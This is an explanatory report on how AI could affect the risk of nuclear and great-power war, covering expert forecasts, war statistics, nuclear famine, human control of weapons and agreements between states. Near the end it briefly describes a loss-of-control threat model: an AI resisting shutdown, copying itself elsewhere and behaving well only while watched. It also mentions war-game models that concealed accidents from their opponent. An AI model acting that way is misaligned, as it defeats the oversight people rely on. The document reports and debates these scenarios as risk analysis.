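Nobody has a reliable formula for predicting a nuclear war, so most forecasts rest on judgement. Williams, Karger and colleagues (*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, 2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5 per cent and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. The table compares these answers with older surveys that the researchers collected and with a poll by a think tank, the Project for Study of the 21st Century (PS21), published in *Experts see increased risk of nuclear war* (2015).

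| Event | Who answered, and when | Period | Chance | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people | 110 experts, 2024 | Before 2045 | 5% | 0.26% |
| Same event | 41 superforecasters, 2024 | Before 2045 | 1% | 0.05% |
| Nuclear weapons kill at least a tenth of humanity | 12 experts, 2022 | By 2050 | 3.4% | 0.12% |
| Same event | 88 superforecasters, 2022 | By 2050 | 1.8% | 0.06% |
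| Nuclear war kills more people than the Second World War | 50 experts, 2015 | 20 years | 6.8% | 0.35% |
| Any nuclear attack | 79 experts, 2005 | 10 years | 20% | 2.2% |

Only the 2022 survey used this report's threshold for a catastrophe, and just 12 of its respondents were experts. Its superforecasters gave a higher probability to the death of a tenth of humanity than the 2024 group gave to the death of 10 million people, which is 80 times fewer. The groups contained different people and the periods differ by about five years, but these differences hardly explain the gap.

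Small yearly risks accumulate over time. If an event has the same probability *p* every year, its chance of happening within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A risk of 1 per cent a year therefore comes to about 18 per cent over 20 years (1 − 0.99^20). Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* points out that, at that rate, nuclear weapons are more likely than not to be used by the end of the century.

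The absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 rules out only the highest estimates of the yearly risk. If the risk were 5 per cent a year, the world would have had less than a 2 per cent chance of going 81 years without an attack. If it were 1 per cent, the chance would have been 44 per cent, so the record fits that figure about as well as a much lower one.

Forecasts of war between great powers are rougher. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke et al., 2026) surveyed 447 strategists and forecasters in November and December 2025. Over the next ten years, more than 40 per cent expected a world war and 78 per cent expected no use of nuclear weapons. These shares of respondents can differ greatly from probabilities. If all 447 put the chance of a world war at 45 per cent, none of them would expect one. Opinion also changes quickly. A year earlier, only 52 per cent had expected no nuclear use.

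The two answers together imply that at least 18 per cent of respondents predicted a world war without any nuclear use. PS21 found something similar in 2015, when its experts put the chance of NATO fighting Russia at up to 21 per cent but the chance of a nuclear war at 4 per cent. That implies about one such war in five would become nuclear. The experts gave war between the United States and China a 14 per cent chance.

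None of these surveys isolated the effect of AI, but Williams and colleagues asked about a related change, ballistic missile submarines becoming easier to detect, and the median participant's forecast stayed the same. The expected risk of a nuclear catastrophe roughly doubled if China invaded Taiwan, which the median expert thought had a 25 per cent chance of happening by 2030, and tripled if Russia and NATO fought each other. Experts seem to worry more about political crises than about technology weakening deterrence, though a crisis is also when weaker deterrence would matter.

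A median can hide enormous disagreement among forecasters. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying within a month from a Russian nuclear weapon over London. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), their estimates ranged from 0.000000005 per cent to 0.02 per cent, so the highest was four million times the lowest.

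### Is the long peace a trend or luck?

Great powers have not fought a major war against each other since 1945, except when American and Chinese forces fought in Korea. Historians call this period the long peace. If the world has become more peaceful, rather than just been lucky, older wars are a poor guide to the future.

The likelihood and death toll of such a war are hard to estimate because wars vary so much in size. Half of the interstate wars since 1823 killed fewer than about 7,900 people in battle, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, finds that the larger wars fit a power law, a pattern in which very large events are rare but much less rare than people tend to expect. Above about 7,000 battle deaths, wars that kill at least ten times as many people are only about 3.4 times as rare. A long run of smaller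 wars therefore doesn't show that very large ones have ended.

Clauset used simulated histories to test whether large wars have become less common. He kept the starting dates of 95 wars between 1823 and 2003 but gave each a size drawn at random from those recorded over the whole period, so that a large war was equally likely before and after 1945. In reality, 19 wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths began between 1823 and 1939, and five between 1940 and 2003. Yet 62 per cent of the simulated histories contained a period at least as long and as quiet as the one after 1940. The present pattern would have to last about another century before it could be statistically distinguished from chance.

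Clauset concludes only that any change cannot have been dramatic. A test that needs another century of data would probably miss a modest improvement, so the result does not rule one out.

Other methods do find changes. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) finds shifts in the pattern of deaths around 1910 and 1950, as well as in the 1830s and in 1994. *Pi-Change* (2026) places breaks at 1913 and 1946, but this is weaker confirmation because its method favoured dates near the start of each world war. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) also finds a change and tries to date it better by adding data on how often certain words were used, which helps only if word use changed at the same time as war did. Breaks on both sides of the world wars could mean that those decades were exceptionally violent, rather than that the decades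 since have been exceptionally peaceful.

Part of the dispute is about whether to count the number of people wars kill or the share of the world's population. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) finds a decline in the share but not in the number. Clauset objects that dividing by world population means assuming that a war in Yemen would become deadlier if Canada's population grew. But the share is the relevant measure for a threshold of a tenth of humanity. The Second World War killed about 3 per cent of the world's people, and the same number of deaths now would be about 1 per cent.

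Clauset's model gives a 43 per cent chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War. Extending the model's curve to 800 million deaths gives roughly 6 per cent a century, or 0.06 per cent a year, which matches the superforecasters' 2022 estimate. The match is probably a coincidence. The 6 per cent figure assumes that the curve holds for a war nearly 50 times as deadly as any in the data. The curve also covers only battle deaths, while most victims of a nuclear war would be civilians.

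### How wars become large

A war could kill many people by starting violently, lasting a long time or growing more intense. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) studied yearly deaths in wars since 1946 and found that growing intensity explains most of the largest wars. Each further year of fighting brings a 10 per cent risk that yearly deaths roughly double and a 1 per cent risk that they rise at least tenfold. Very large civil wars tend to become less intense, but large wars between states seem as likely to escalate further as to subside. The finding about wars between states is less certain, because only 22 of the wars with yearly figures were between states or fought by a state outside its own territory.

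The simulations matched the largest interstate wars best when the intensity of fighting could change twice a year instead of once. This suggests that AI could make wars deadlier even if it doesn't favour escalation. If AI helps armies adapt faster, the intensity of fighting would change more times before a war ends, and in a few wars it would rise many times in a row. This is a conjecture from a model, and yearly data cannot show how a nuclear war lasting a day would develop.

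### When smaller wars draw in great powers

Great powers can also enter wars that others began. Kempkey and colleagues break this risk down into four factors, and their August 2026 study describes three ways smaller wars could make great-power war more likely.

Smaller wars can lead to war between great powers most directly through allies and proxies, the local forces that great powers support. China is putting pressure on Philippine ships near Second Thomas Shoal, a reef in the South China Sea, and an incident there could bring in the United States under its defence treaty with the Philippines. Smaller wars can also damage relations between great powers by shifting alliances, spreading disinformation and making forbidden practices seem normal. In 2024, the world had 61 conflicts involving at least one state, the most since records began in 1946. Finally, smaller wars serve as testing grounds.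 China, Russia, Iran and North Korea exchange lessons and components from the war in Ukraine, and rivals buy more autonomous weapons in response.

The Cold War's proxy wars never led to direct war between the superpowers, but Kempkey and colleagues argue that the danger was high and that people managed it. Between 1977 and 1984, American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms, nearly three a week. In a study of 58 cases in which great powers had promised to defend an ally, adversaries escalated anyway 41 per cent of the time. Luck could also have played a part, since even if 100 crises each had a 1 per cent chance of becoming a superpower war, there would be a 37 per cent chance that none of them did.

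Kempkey and colleagues expect AI to weaken the arrangements that kept those crises under control. Forged recordings could make it harder for leaders to believe what a rival tells them, and faster systems could leave them with less time to talk. Great powers could once keep some distance from what their proxies did, but shared AI surveillance would involve them more closely. A proxy's autonomous weapon might also hit a great power's ship by mistake. On the other hand, Russia used proxies in eastern Ukraine from 2014 to 2022 partly to avoid a direct confrontation, and AI that makes such support easier to conceal could also help avoid one. Kempkey and colleagues accept that AI tools for early warning and crisis communication might even reverse the weakening they expect.

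They decline to estimate the total risk, but the forecasts in the table give a sense of scale. If a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity has a 2 to 3 per cent chance by 2050 without any effect from AI, then AI would add 2 to 3 percentage points if it doubled the risk, but only 0.2 to 0.3 if it raised the risk by a tenth.

### Deaths from blast and from hunger

The best-known estimates of nuclear famine come from Xia and colleagues (*Nature Food*, 2022), who combined models of climate, crops and fisheries. Smoke from burning cities would block sunlight for years, and harvests would fail. The table gives three of their scenarios, with warhead sizes in kilotons (thousands of tonnes of TNT). The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons.

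| War | Soot in the upper atmosphere | Immediate deaths | Others without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 warheads of 15 kilotons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 250 warheads of 100 kilotons | 37 million tonnes | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| United States and Russia, 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

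These estimates assume that countries stop trading food. *Extinction of the human species* cites the totals of over 2 billion and over 5 billion deaths, but notes that Reisner and colleagues, at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, predicted less soot and milder effects. Even in the largest war, the immediate deaths fall well short of 800 million. Whether a nuclear war would be a catastrophe in the sense used here therefore depends mainly on how many people starve, which depends largely on how much soot the war produces.

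Scientists broadly agree that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, would cool the planet. Rain can wash soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot in the stratosphere can stay there for years. Scientists disagree about how much of a modern city would burn, how much soot the fires would produce and what share of it would reach the stratosphere. If each could be half or twice the best guess, the amount reaching the stratosphere could be from an eighth of the central estimate to eight times as much.

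Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that since the 1980s, scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally predicted severe cooling, while critics have often worked at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. Ross suspects that this split is not a coincidence, because severe cooling would make even a successful first strike disastrous for the attacker. An employer's interests are a reason to check the laboratories' assumptions carefully, but we can't tell from them whether the fires would send soot into the stratosphere.

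The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent review requested by the US Congress, did not settle the dispute. The committee proposed four scenarios for future research, with 1, 150, 400 and 2,000 warheads, but it did no modelling, gave no death tolls and left out radioactive fallout. It found that uncertainty accumulates at every step from the explosions to the harvest, and is especially large for the fires and for how people would respond. It judged that countries would be more likely to use about half of their arsenals than all of them. Its largest scenario has less than half as many warheads as the American–Russian war in Xia and colleagues' study. A United Nations panel plans to publish its own assessment in 2027.

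A war that produced less soot could still cause a famine. The National Academies warn that damage could spread through supply chains, finance and communications. Farms far from any explosion could lose their fuel and fertiliser, and countries that import food could lose their suppliers. Models of cooling alone leave out these deaths, but assuming that all food trade stops may overstate the death toll, because governments might ration food, feed people the grain now given to animals and resume trade.

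### What AI could add to the destruction

Nuclear weapons can already cause destruction on this scale without AI, so the evidence that AI could make war more likely is more relevant than predictions of new weapons. Some of those predictions also have support.

The evidence is strongest for large numbers of cheap autonomous weapons. Kempkey and colleagues report that a Ukrainian AI system marks about 12,000 Russian targets a week in drone footage. They also cite a 2026 RAND assessment that cheaper uncrewed systems could favour the countries able to build the most, though advanced ships and aircraft would keep a role. But even if a country built 20 million drones a year and each one killed a person, it would need 40 years to kill 800 million people. Drones could make a conventional war much deadlier, but they would probably contribute to a catastrophe mainly by leading to nuclear war.

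There is also some evidence that arms production could speed up. The war in Ukraine has cut the time it takes to develop new drones from years to months. AI might speed up whole industries in the same way, but this is conjecture, since factories also need machines, metals and electricity. States have already built enormous numbers of weapons without AI. The world had more than 70,000 nuclear warheads at the peak in the 1980s and has about 12,500 now. If AI made weapons cheaper, it could help governments return to such numbers, but they would still have to decide to do so.

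In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours. AI can help people find flaws in software, so more attacks of this kind are plausible. A cyberattack that killed hundreds of millions of people would have to be far larger and longer-lasting than any so far. It would have to disable power, water and food supplies across whole continents, and keep them disabled while engineers tried to repair them.

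New weapons of mass destruction are the most speculative addition and could be the most destructive. Martin considers biological weapons and cyberattacks the most worrying in the near term. He places autonomous drones and faster weapons research further off, and advanced nuclear arms and weapons in orbit further still. He says that he scored these scenarios by intuition. AI could help with biological research, but a government would still need to produce and deliver a weapon. A contagious weapon could also spread to the attacker's own people, so it would be a poor way to win a war, though a government that expects to lose might be tempted to threaten its use.

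### Could AI make wars rarer or shorter?

More accurate weapons can destroy the same targets with less destruction around them. The distance at which an explosion can destroy a hardened target grows with the cube root of the explosion's power, so a warhead that lands half as far from its target needs only an eighth of the power. Conventional missiles can now destroy some targets that once required nuclear weapons. If AI improves accuracy further, a war might burn fewer cities and produce less soot. But greater accuracy also makes a rival's missiles easier to destroy, which gives both sides more reason to strike early.

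Better information could prevent some wars. Governments sometimes fight because each expects to win, and if AI gave both the same accurate forecast, they would have more reason to settle. But data on past wars suggest this benefit is limited. Clauset and colleagues found that wars were as likely to escalate as to de-escalate from one year to the next, even though fighting should calm them by revealing which side is stronger. They suggest this may be due to commitment problems, where one side can't trust the other to keep a deal, which better information would not remove.

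The most promising possibility may be that stronger defences deter invasion. In Ukraine, cheap drones and constant surveillance have caused heavy losses in massed attacks by armoured vehicles. If governments expect an invasion to fail, they have less reason to begin one, and less reason to fear that a neighbour will. But strong defences may not shorten a war that has already started. Neither Russia nor Ukraine could easily break through the other's lines, and the fighting went on for years.

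## Would human control and agreements between states prevent such a war?

A government can quickly promise that a person will always make the decision to attack, whereas stronger defences take years to build. The promise wouldn't stop a leader who wants a preventive war, because that leader would be the one making the decision. It could prevent wars that start from false reports, automated reactions or bad advice, provided the person who decides can tell when the machine is wrong and can act on that.

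### What an officer needs in order to refuse

An officer who checks a machine needs time to think, information from another source, authority to refuse, and knowledge of how the machine tends to fail. If one of these is missing, the other three can be useless. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being present, independently of the others, the chance of having all four would be 0.8^4, or about 41 per cent.

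Human control has occasionally worked even in poor conditions. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American destroyer crews dropped practice depth charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. They did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Its captain was out of radio contact with Moscow and reportedly wanted to ready the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, another officer aboard, is said to have talked him out of it, though accounts of the argument differ. Arkhipov had little time and almost no information, but he had the standing to contradict the captain because he was chief of staff of the submarine's brigade.

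Officers who approve targets by the hundred have much less opportunity to object. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that Israel's army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told the magazine that they often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

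An officer who spends 20 seconds on each name can approve 1,000 names in under six hours, and at that error rate about 100 of them would be wrong. Spending 20 minutes on each name would take 42 eight-hour shifts. Knowing the error rate doesn't help much if the officer has no time to find out which names are wrong.

A person can also approve an attack when none of the four conditions is met. A ship's officer might have ten seconds to approve a shot, see only what the targeting software displays, face punishment for leaving the fleet undefended, and never have seen the software make a mistake. The ship's records would still show that a person authorised the shot.

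Presidents similarly depend on other people's preparation. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) warns that the speed AI makes possible may endanger human oversight of the plans behind nuclear decisions as well as the decisions themselves. Daryl Kimball, the association's director, wrote it and quoted the commander of US nuclear forces, who said in March 2026 that AI was now "integral" to the command's mission of analysing vast streams of data. If software discards ten of twelve possible responses before the president sees the list, the president can choose only between the remaining two.

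### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Someone also has to decide which uses of AI need human approval, and a dispute over this has reached the US courts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused to accept these restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a supplier from military work.

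Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February 2026 that the best available models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, though he didn't rule out such weapons in the future. He also argued that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI can do with personal data that the government may legally buy. Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans for either use, but that the armed forces, under an elected government, should decide how to use their tools within the law. They also argued that a company that could influence its model after selling it was a security risk.

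On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The majority accepted the argument about the company's influence over its models. In August a federal court in California had ruled against a parallel designation made under a different law, finding that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

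A developer usually knows more than its customers about how a model fails, which an officer needs to know, but voters can't remove a company's managers if they dislike the limits those managers set on a model's use. A supplier's terms are a weak safeguard against war in any case, because the Pentagon buys models from several companies and no American contract restrains the Chinese or Russian armed forces.

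### What governments have promised

The American promise to keep humans involved in decisions about nuclear weapons began as a minor item. Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that when he suggested it at the White House in mid-2021, defence officials wondered why anyone would let AI make such a decision. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review then committed the United States to keeping "a human in the loop" for every critical step in informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. Britain and France adopted versions of this commitment later that year.

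When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). The statement covers only that decision, so AI could write the warning, rank the options and transmit the order without contradicting it. Pranay Vaddi, then the White House's senior director for arms control, told ChinaTalk that he wouldn't call it an agreement, since it consists of matching sentences in two summaries of a meeting. He said each country would have to understand how the other is building AI into its forces to turn the statement into something real, but that information is a closely kept secret.

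| Date | Who took part | What they said about AI | What it obliges anyone to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi, in Lima | People should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing enforceable |
| 2025 | UN General Assembly, 118 votes to 9 | People should control and oversee nuclear command, control and communications | Nothing, as the Assembly can only recommend |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi, in Washington | They will hold talks on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents | To talk, with no penalty for stopping |
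| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi, in Shenzhen | People should be involved in major military operations, by the American account | Nothing enforceable |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump, Xi and Putin, in Shenzhen | No reported limit on AI in nuclear command | To discuss nuclear risks, at no set date |
| 21 November 2026 | Parties to a UN weapons convention, in Geneva | Experts will draft rules on autonomous weapons within two years | To work on a text, with no limit on weapons yet |

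Nine countries, including the United States, Russia, Britain and France, opposed the UN resolution on nuclear command, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Three of these had already promised human control of nuclear use, so they may have objected to the resolution's scope. The resolution covers the whole communications system around the decision, where McGuire thinks AI belongs. The American government had also changed. In 2024 only North Korea and Russia voted against a broader text on military AI in a UN committee, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. A year later the United States voted against that text's successor.

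Countries without nuclear weapons have gone further, but with little effect on those that have them. At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on the nine nuclear-armed states to keep their arsenals under human control. All nine boycotted the conference, according to The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

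The talks between Washington and Beijing are more promising because they involve the two militaries most likely to face each other. During Xi's visit in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold regular exchanges on AI and create a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical wording from both governments. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) reports that China's summary added that AI "must be kept under human control". Lonergan notes that China worries about AI as a threat to the ruling party as well as to international security, so Beijing may mean something broader by "control" than having an officer approve a strike.

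### What happened in Shenzhen and Geneva

Before the November summit in Shenzhen, diplomats from the United States, China and Russia spent weeks exploring a joint statement to limit AI in nuclear command and control, according to a South China Morning Post report retold by the Bulgarian site Поглед.инфо. The site noted that nobody had confirmed a final text, and no such statement seems to have followed. The summit's peace declaration had four points, on nuclear risks, UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials, according to *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026). Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* also mentions a pledge of closer cooperation on AI, but other accounts don't. Putin acknowledged that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace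 declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

Trump and Xi also met separately. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had urged cooperation to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), which reports both versions. Even under Bessent's version, a commander could arguably order an operation and then let drones choose their own targets for days. The agreement also would not cover two patrol boats that fired on each other under software control, because that would not be a major operation.

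Two days later in Geneva, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). In October, 163 states had supported negotiating one. But WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* points out that the convention works by consensus, so any country can block an agreement. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. Even a strict treaty on these weapons would probably leave out decision-support systems, including the chatbot that misread the Chinese ship's cargo.

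### Rules for encounters at sea

Lonergan describes the new US–Chinese arrangements as confidence-building measures, which aim to reduce misunderstanding without limiting weapons. The best-known model dates from the Cold War, when American and Soviet ships and aircraft harassed each other so closely that some collided. In May 1972 the two governments agreed that their ships would keep clear of one another, signal what they were doing and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers. Their naval officers then met every year to review complaints.

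In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. It might require uncrewed ships and aircraft to keep a set distance from crewed ones, show a signal when nobody is steering them, and withdraw when fired upon. These rules would make a flash war less likely, because if a drone retreats instead of shooting back, the fighting stops unless a person orders more.

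The 1972 accord covered behaviour that each navy could see, so neither had to inspect the other's equipment. An agreement on drones would have the same advantage, but rules of this kind wouldn't help with cyber operations, where there is no distance to measure and it may take weeks to identify the attacker. Both sides also have to agree on where the rules apply. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters that Moscow claimed as its own. China and the United States disagree about rights of passage in much of the South China Sea, and the non-binding rules they agreed in 2014 for encounters there have not ended dangerous manoeuvres.

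### Hotlines for AI failures

A hotline could stop a false report or a malfunction from turning into a war. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* by mistake, President Johnson used the hotline to Moscow to explain that American aircraft were flying to the ship's aid and not joining the Arab–Israeli war. A hotline for AI incidents could be used to explain that a drone had attacked without orders. People would have to send that message, because none of the models in Payne's nuclear games ever disclosed an accident to its opponent.

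A crisis hotline also helps only if the other side answers. China suspended its military hotline with the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and contacts remained limited after the two countries agreed to restore it in late 2023, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. When American fighters shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. Officers from both countries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to discuss crisis communication, but the Pentagon gave no details of any agreement.

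The state receiving the call also has to believe it. Suppose China thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a drone strike on its ship was an accident. The United States would call to say it was an accident after 90 per cent of real accidents, but also after 60 per cent of deliberate attacks. The call then raises China's estimate only to 60 per cent. If the United States must also send the drone's recorded data, and could forge it convincingly after only 10 per cent of deliberate attacks, the estimate rises to 90 per cent. But recordings good enough to convince China would also show how the drone finds its targets.

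### Shared tests and limits on early warning

Bessent expects the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Shared tests could show whether a model recommends escalation or invents facts in intelligence reports. Taking part is in each side's own interest, because each benefits if the other's systems raise fewer false alarms. In the early 1960s, American officials publicly described the coded locks on their nuclear weapons, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would install its own.

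Realistic tests would be harder to share, because a scenario about defending Taiwan could reveal how the United States plans to defend it. A model could also pass the shared test but fail once an army connects it to secret data or an enemy starts feeding it false information.

A separate agreement could limit automation in early warning, to keep a false alarm from starting a nuclear war. But a ban on AI there would rule out systems that might recognise a false alarm that tired officers had missed. How a government connects the AI to its existing sensors matters more. In the earlier example, one warning system produced 9,999 false alarms per million readings. Adding an equally accurate and independent AI system cuts this to about 100 if both must detect an attack before anyone acts, but raises it to about 19,900 if an alarm from either is enough. A frightened government might choose the second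 arrangement because it misses fewer real attacks.

A useful agreement might require a second kind of sensor to confirm a warning before any forces go on higher alert, and forbid any automatic link between warning and launch. Outsiders could not easily check either rule, because governments hide how their warning systems work so that an enemy can't use that knowledge to try to blind them.

### Checking software and chips

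New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. While its inspections lasted, they let each side count the warheads on the other's missiles under covers that hid the warheads' design. There is no similarly simple way to inspect software, because an army can replace the code within hours of an inspection, and an inspector who understood the code could learn how to fool it.

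Sealed records might help after an incident. Each army could log every human approval of an attack and publish a daily digital fingerprint of the log, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but would no longer match if anyone changed an entry. If a strike caused a dispute, the army would disclose only the entry for that strike, and the fingerprint would show that nobody had changed it since the fingerprint was published. It couldn't show whether the entry was true when it was written, or how long the officer had considered the attack before approving it.

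Large AI projects are easier to check than weapons because they need many thousands of specialised chips. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described a method in which chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the training. Inspectors would read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and rerun parts of the training to see whether the results matched. If a secret project used 1 per cent of a country's declared chips, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the project's chips (1 − 0.99^300).

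Monitoring a sample of declared chips could make preventive war over AI less likely by reassuring a government that its rival wasn't close to a decisive breakthrough. But the sample would leave out any chips the rival hadn't declared, and inspectors who visited a data centre would learn things that could help their own side sabotage it. The monitoring devices also create suspicion. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia over fears that its H20 chips could be tracked or disabled remotely. Bessent said in November 2026 that China was ordering few American chips while trying to develop its own, so any such scheme would need Chinese manufacturers to build the monitoring in. Monitoring would also reveal little about weapons, since a drone can run its targeting software on a single small chip.

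### Does restraint weaken deterrence?

A state that keeps human checks while its rival drops them could lose the first battle of a war, as in the delegation game. If the rival expects to win that battle, it has more reason to attack. On this view, one-sided restraint makes war more likely, and a promise that nobody can verify is worse than none, because only honest governments will keep it.

The argument is weakest for nuclear weapons. A country whose submarines can retaliate days after an attack gains little by ordering retaliation a few seconds sooner, so it can keep a person in charge whatever its rivals do. The United States made its promise in 2022, two years before China joined it, without any obvious loss of deterrence. Deterrence also requires the rival to believe it will be safe if it doesn't attack, and a force that might fire because of a software error makes that harder to believe.

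Confidence-building measures barely reduce a country's military strength, as Lonergan's account implies. They don't slow AI development or change the balance of power between the two countries. That makes them easier to accept, but they also leave the pressure to automate in place.

The objection is stronger for drones and cyber operations, where seconds can decide a fight and a rival's settings are hardest to see. A government could build a fully autonomous mode, keep it switched off and require a senior commander's order to turn it on. In peacetime a person would still approve every shot, and a rival would know that jamming the radio links wouldn't disarm the fleet. But in a crisis, each side would have to guess whether the other had already given the order.

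## How does this risk compare with losing control of AI?

A government that gives its weapons a fully autonomous mode expects to be able to switch that mode off. Many people who build AI worry more about systems that nobody could switch off. In 2026 that fear drew far more public attention than the danger of a war fought with AI, which some critics think should take priority.

### The case for putting war first

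Ten days after CNN broke the story of the Chinese ship, Biddle (2026) complained in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that politicians and journalists were asking whether rogue AI would end humanity, but few were putting the same question to the Pentagon. Biddle thought the usual accounts of how a language model might kill everyone were vague, such as those involving a new biological weapon or thousands of AI agents attacking vital infrastructure at once. The ship incident, by contrast, was a real case in which people supervised the AI and still nearly acted on its mistake.

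War can become catastrophic without any new invention, because nuclear warheads and the procedures for launching them already exist. Great powers have fought before, and false alarms have brought nuclear forces to higher readiness. If AI progress stopped tomorrow, loss of control would become much less likely, but armed forces would still have today's unreliable chatbots. According to Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar argument in The Guardian, saying that policymakers worry too much about hypothetical superintelligence and too little about unreliable AI in high-stakes settings.

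Biddle goes too far in writing that the incident could have led to human extinction. A boarding would still have been far from a nuclear war, and even under the worst famine estimates for such a war, billions of people would survive. The argument is stronger as a claim about which danger is closer.

### The case for putting loss of control first

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent, though he judged current models low-risk. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called that figure "not unreasonable". Hinton's own estimate is 10 to 20 per cent. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*,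 has warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself.

The argument behind these estimates starts with companies' attempts to build AI systems that outperform people at almost everything. Nobody can yet guarantee which goals such a system will acquire in training, and power and resources are useful for almost any goal. A system with the wrong goal might therefore try to gain power and avoid being switched off, and it might succeed if it were more capable than its operators.

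An AI that people had lost control of would also respond to whatever they did to stop it. It could copy itself to other computers before engineers cut the power, or behave well until they stopped watching. The smoke from a nuclear war, by contrast, would clear after some years whether or not the survivors made good decisions. An enemy government adapts too, but its leaders want to live and usually want something they can get by negotiating. An AI that no longer needed people might have no reason to leave any alive, or to let any survivors regain power.

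Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that these risks could arise at several stages, including long after the first AGI. A world that built one safe system would still have to build the next one safely. However, each step is open to dispute, and a personal estimate like Hubinger's cannot be checked against a record of similar events.

### Doubts about both

Some critics reject the whole comparison. Prospect's article objects mainly to how the AI industry has set the terms of the debate, and less to the numbers. It says journalists treat engineers' fears as expert knowledge and sideline critics. *AI Hype Goes Nucular* makes a similar argument about coverage of war games. It argues that articles calling chatbots morally bad for choosing nuclear war reinforce the belief that chatbots are intelligent, which is good marketing for their makers.

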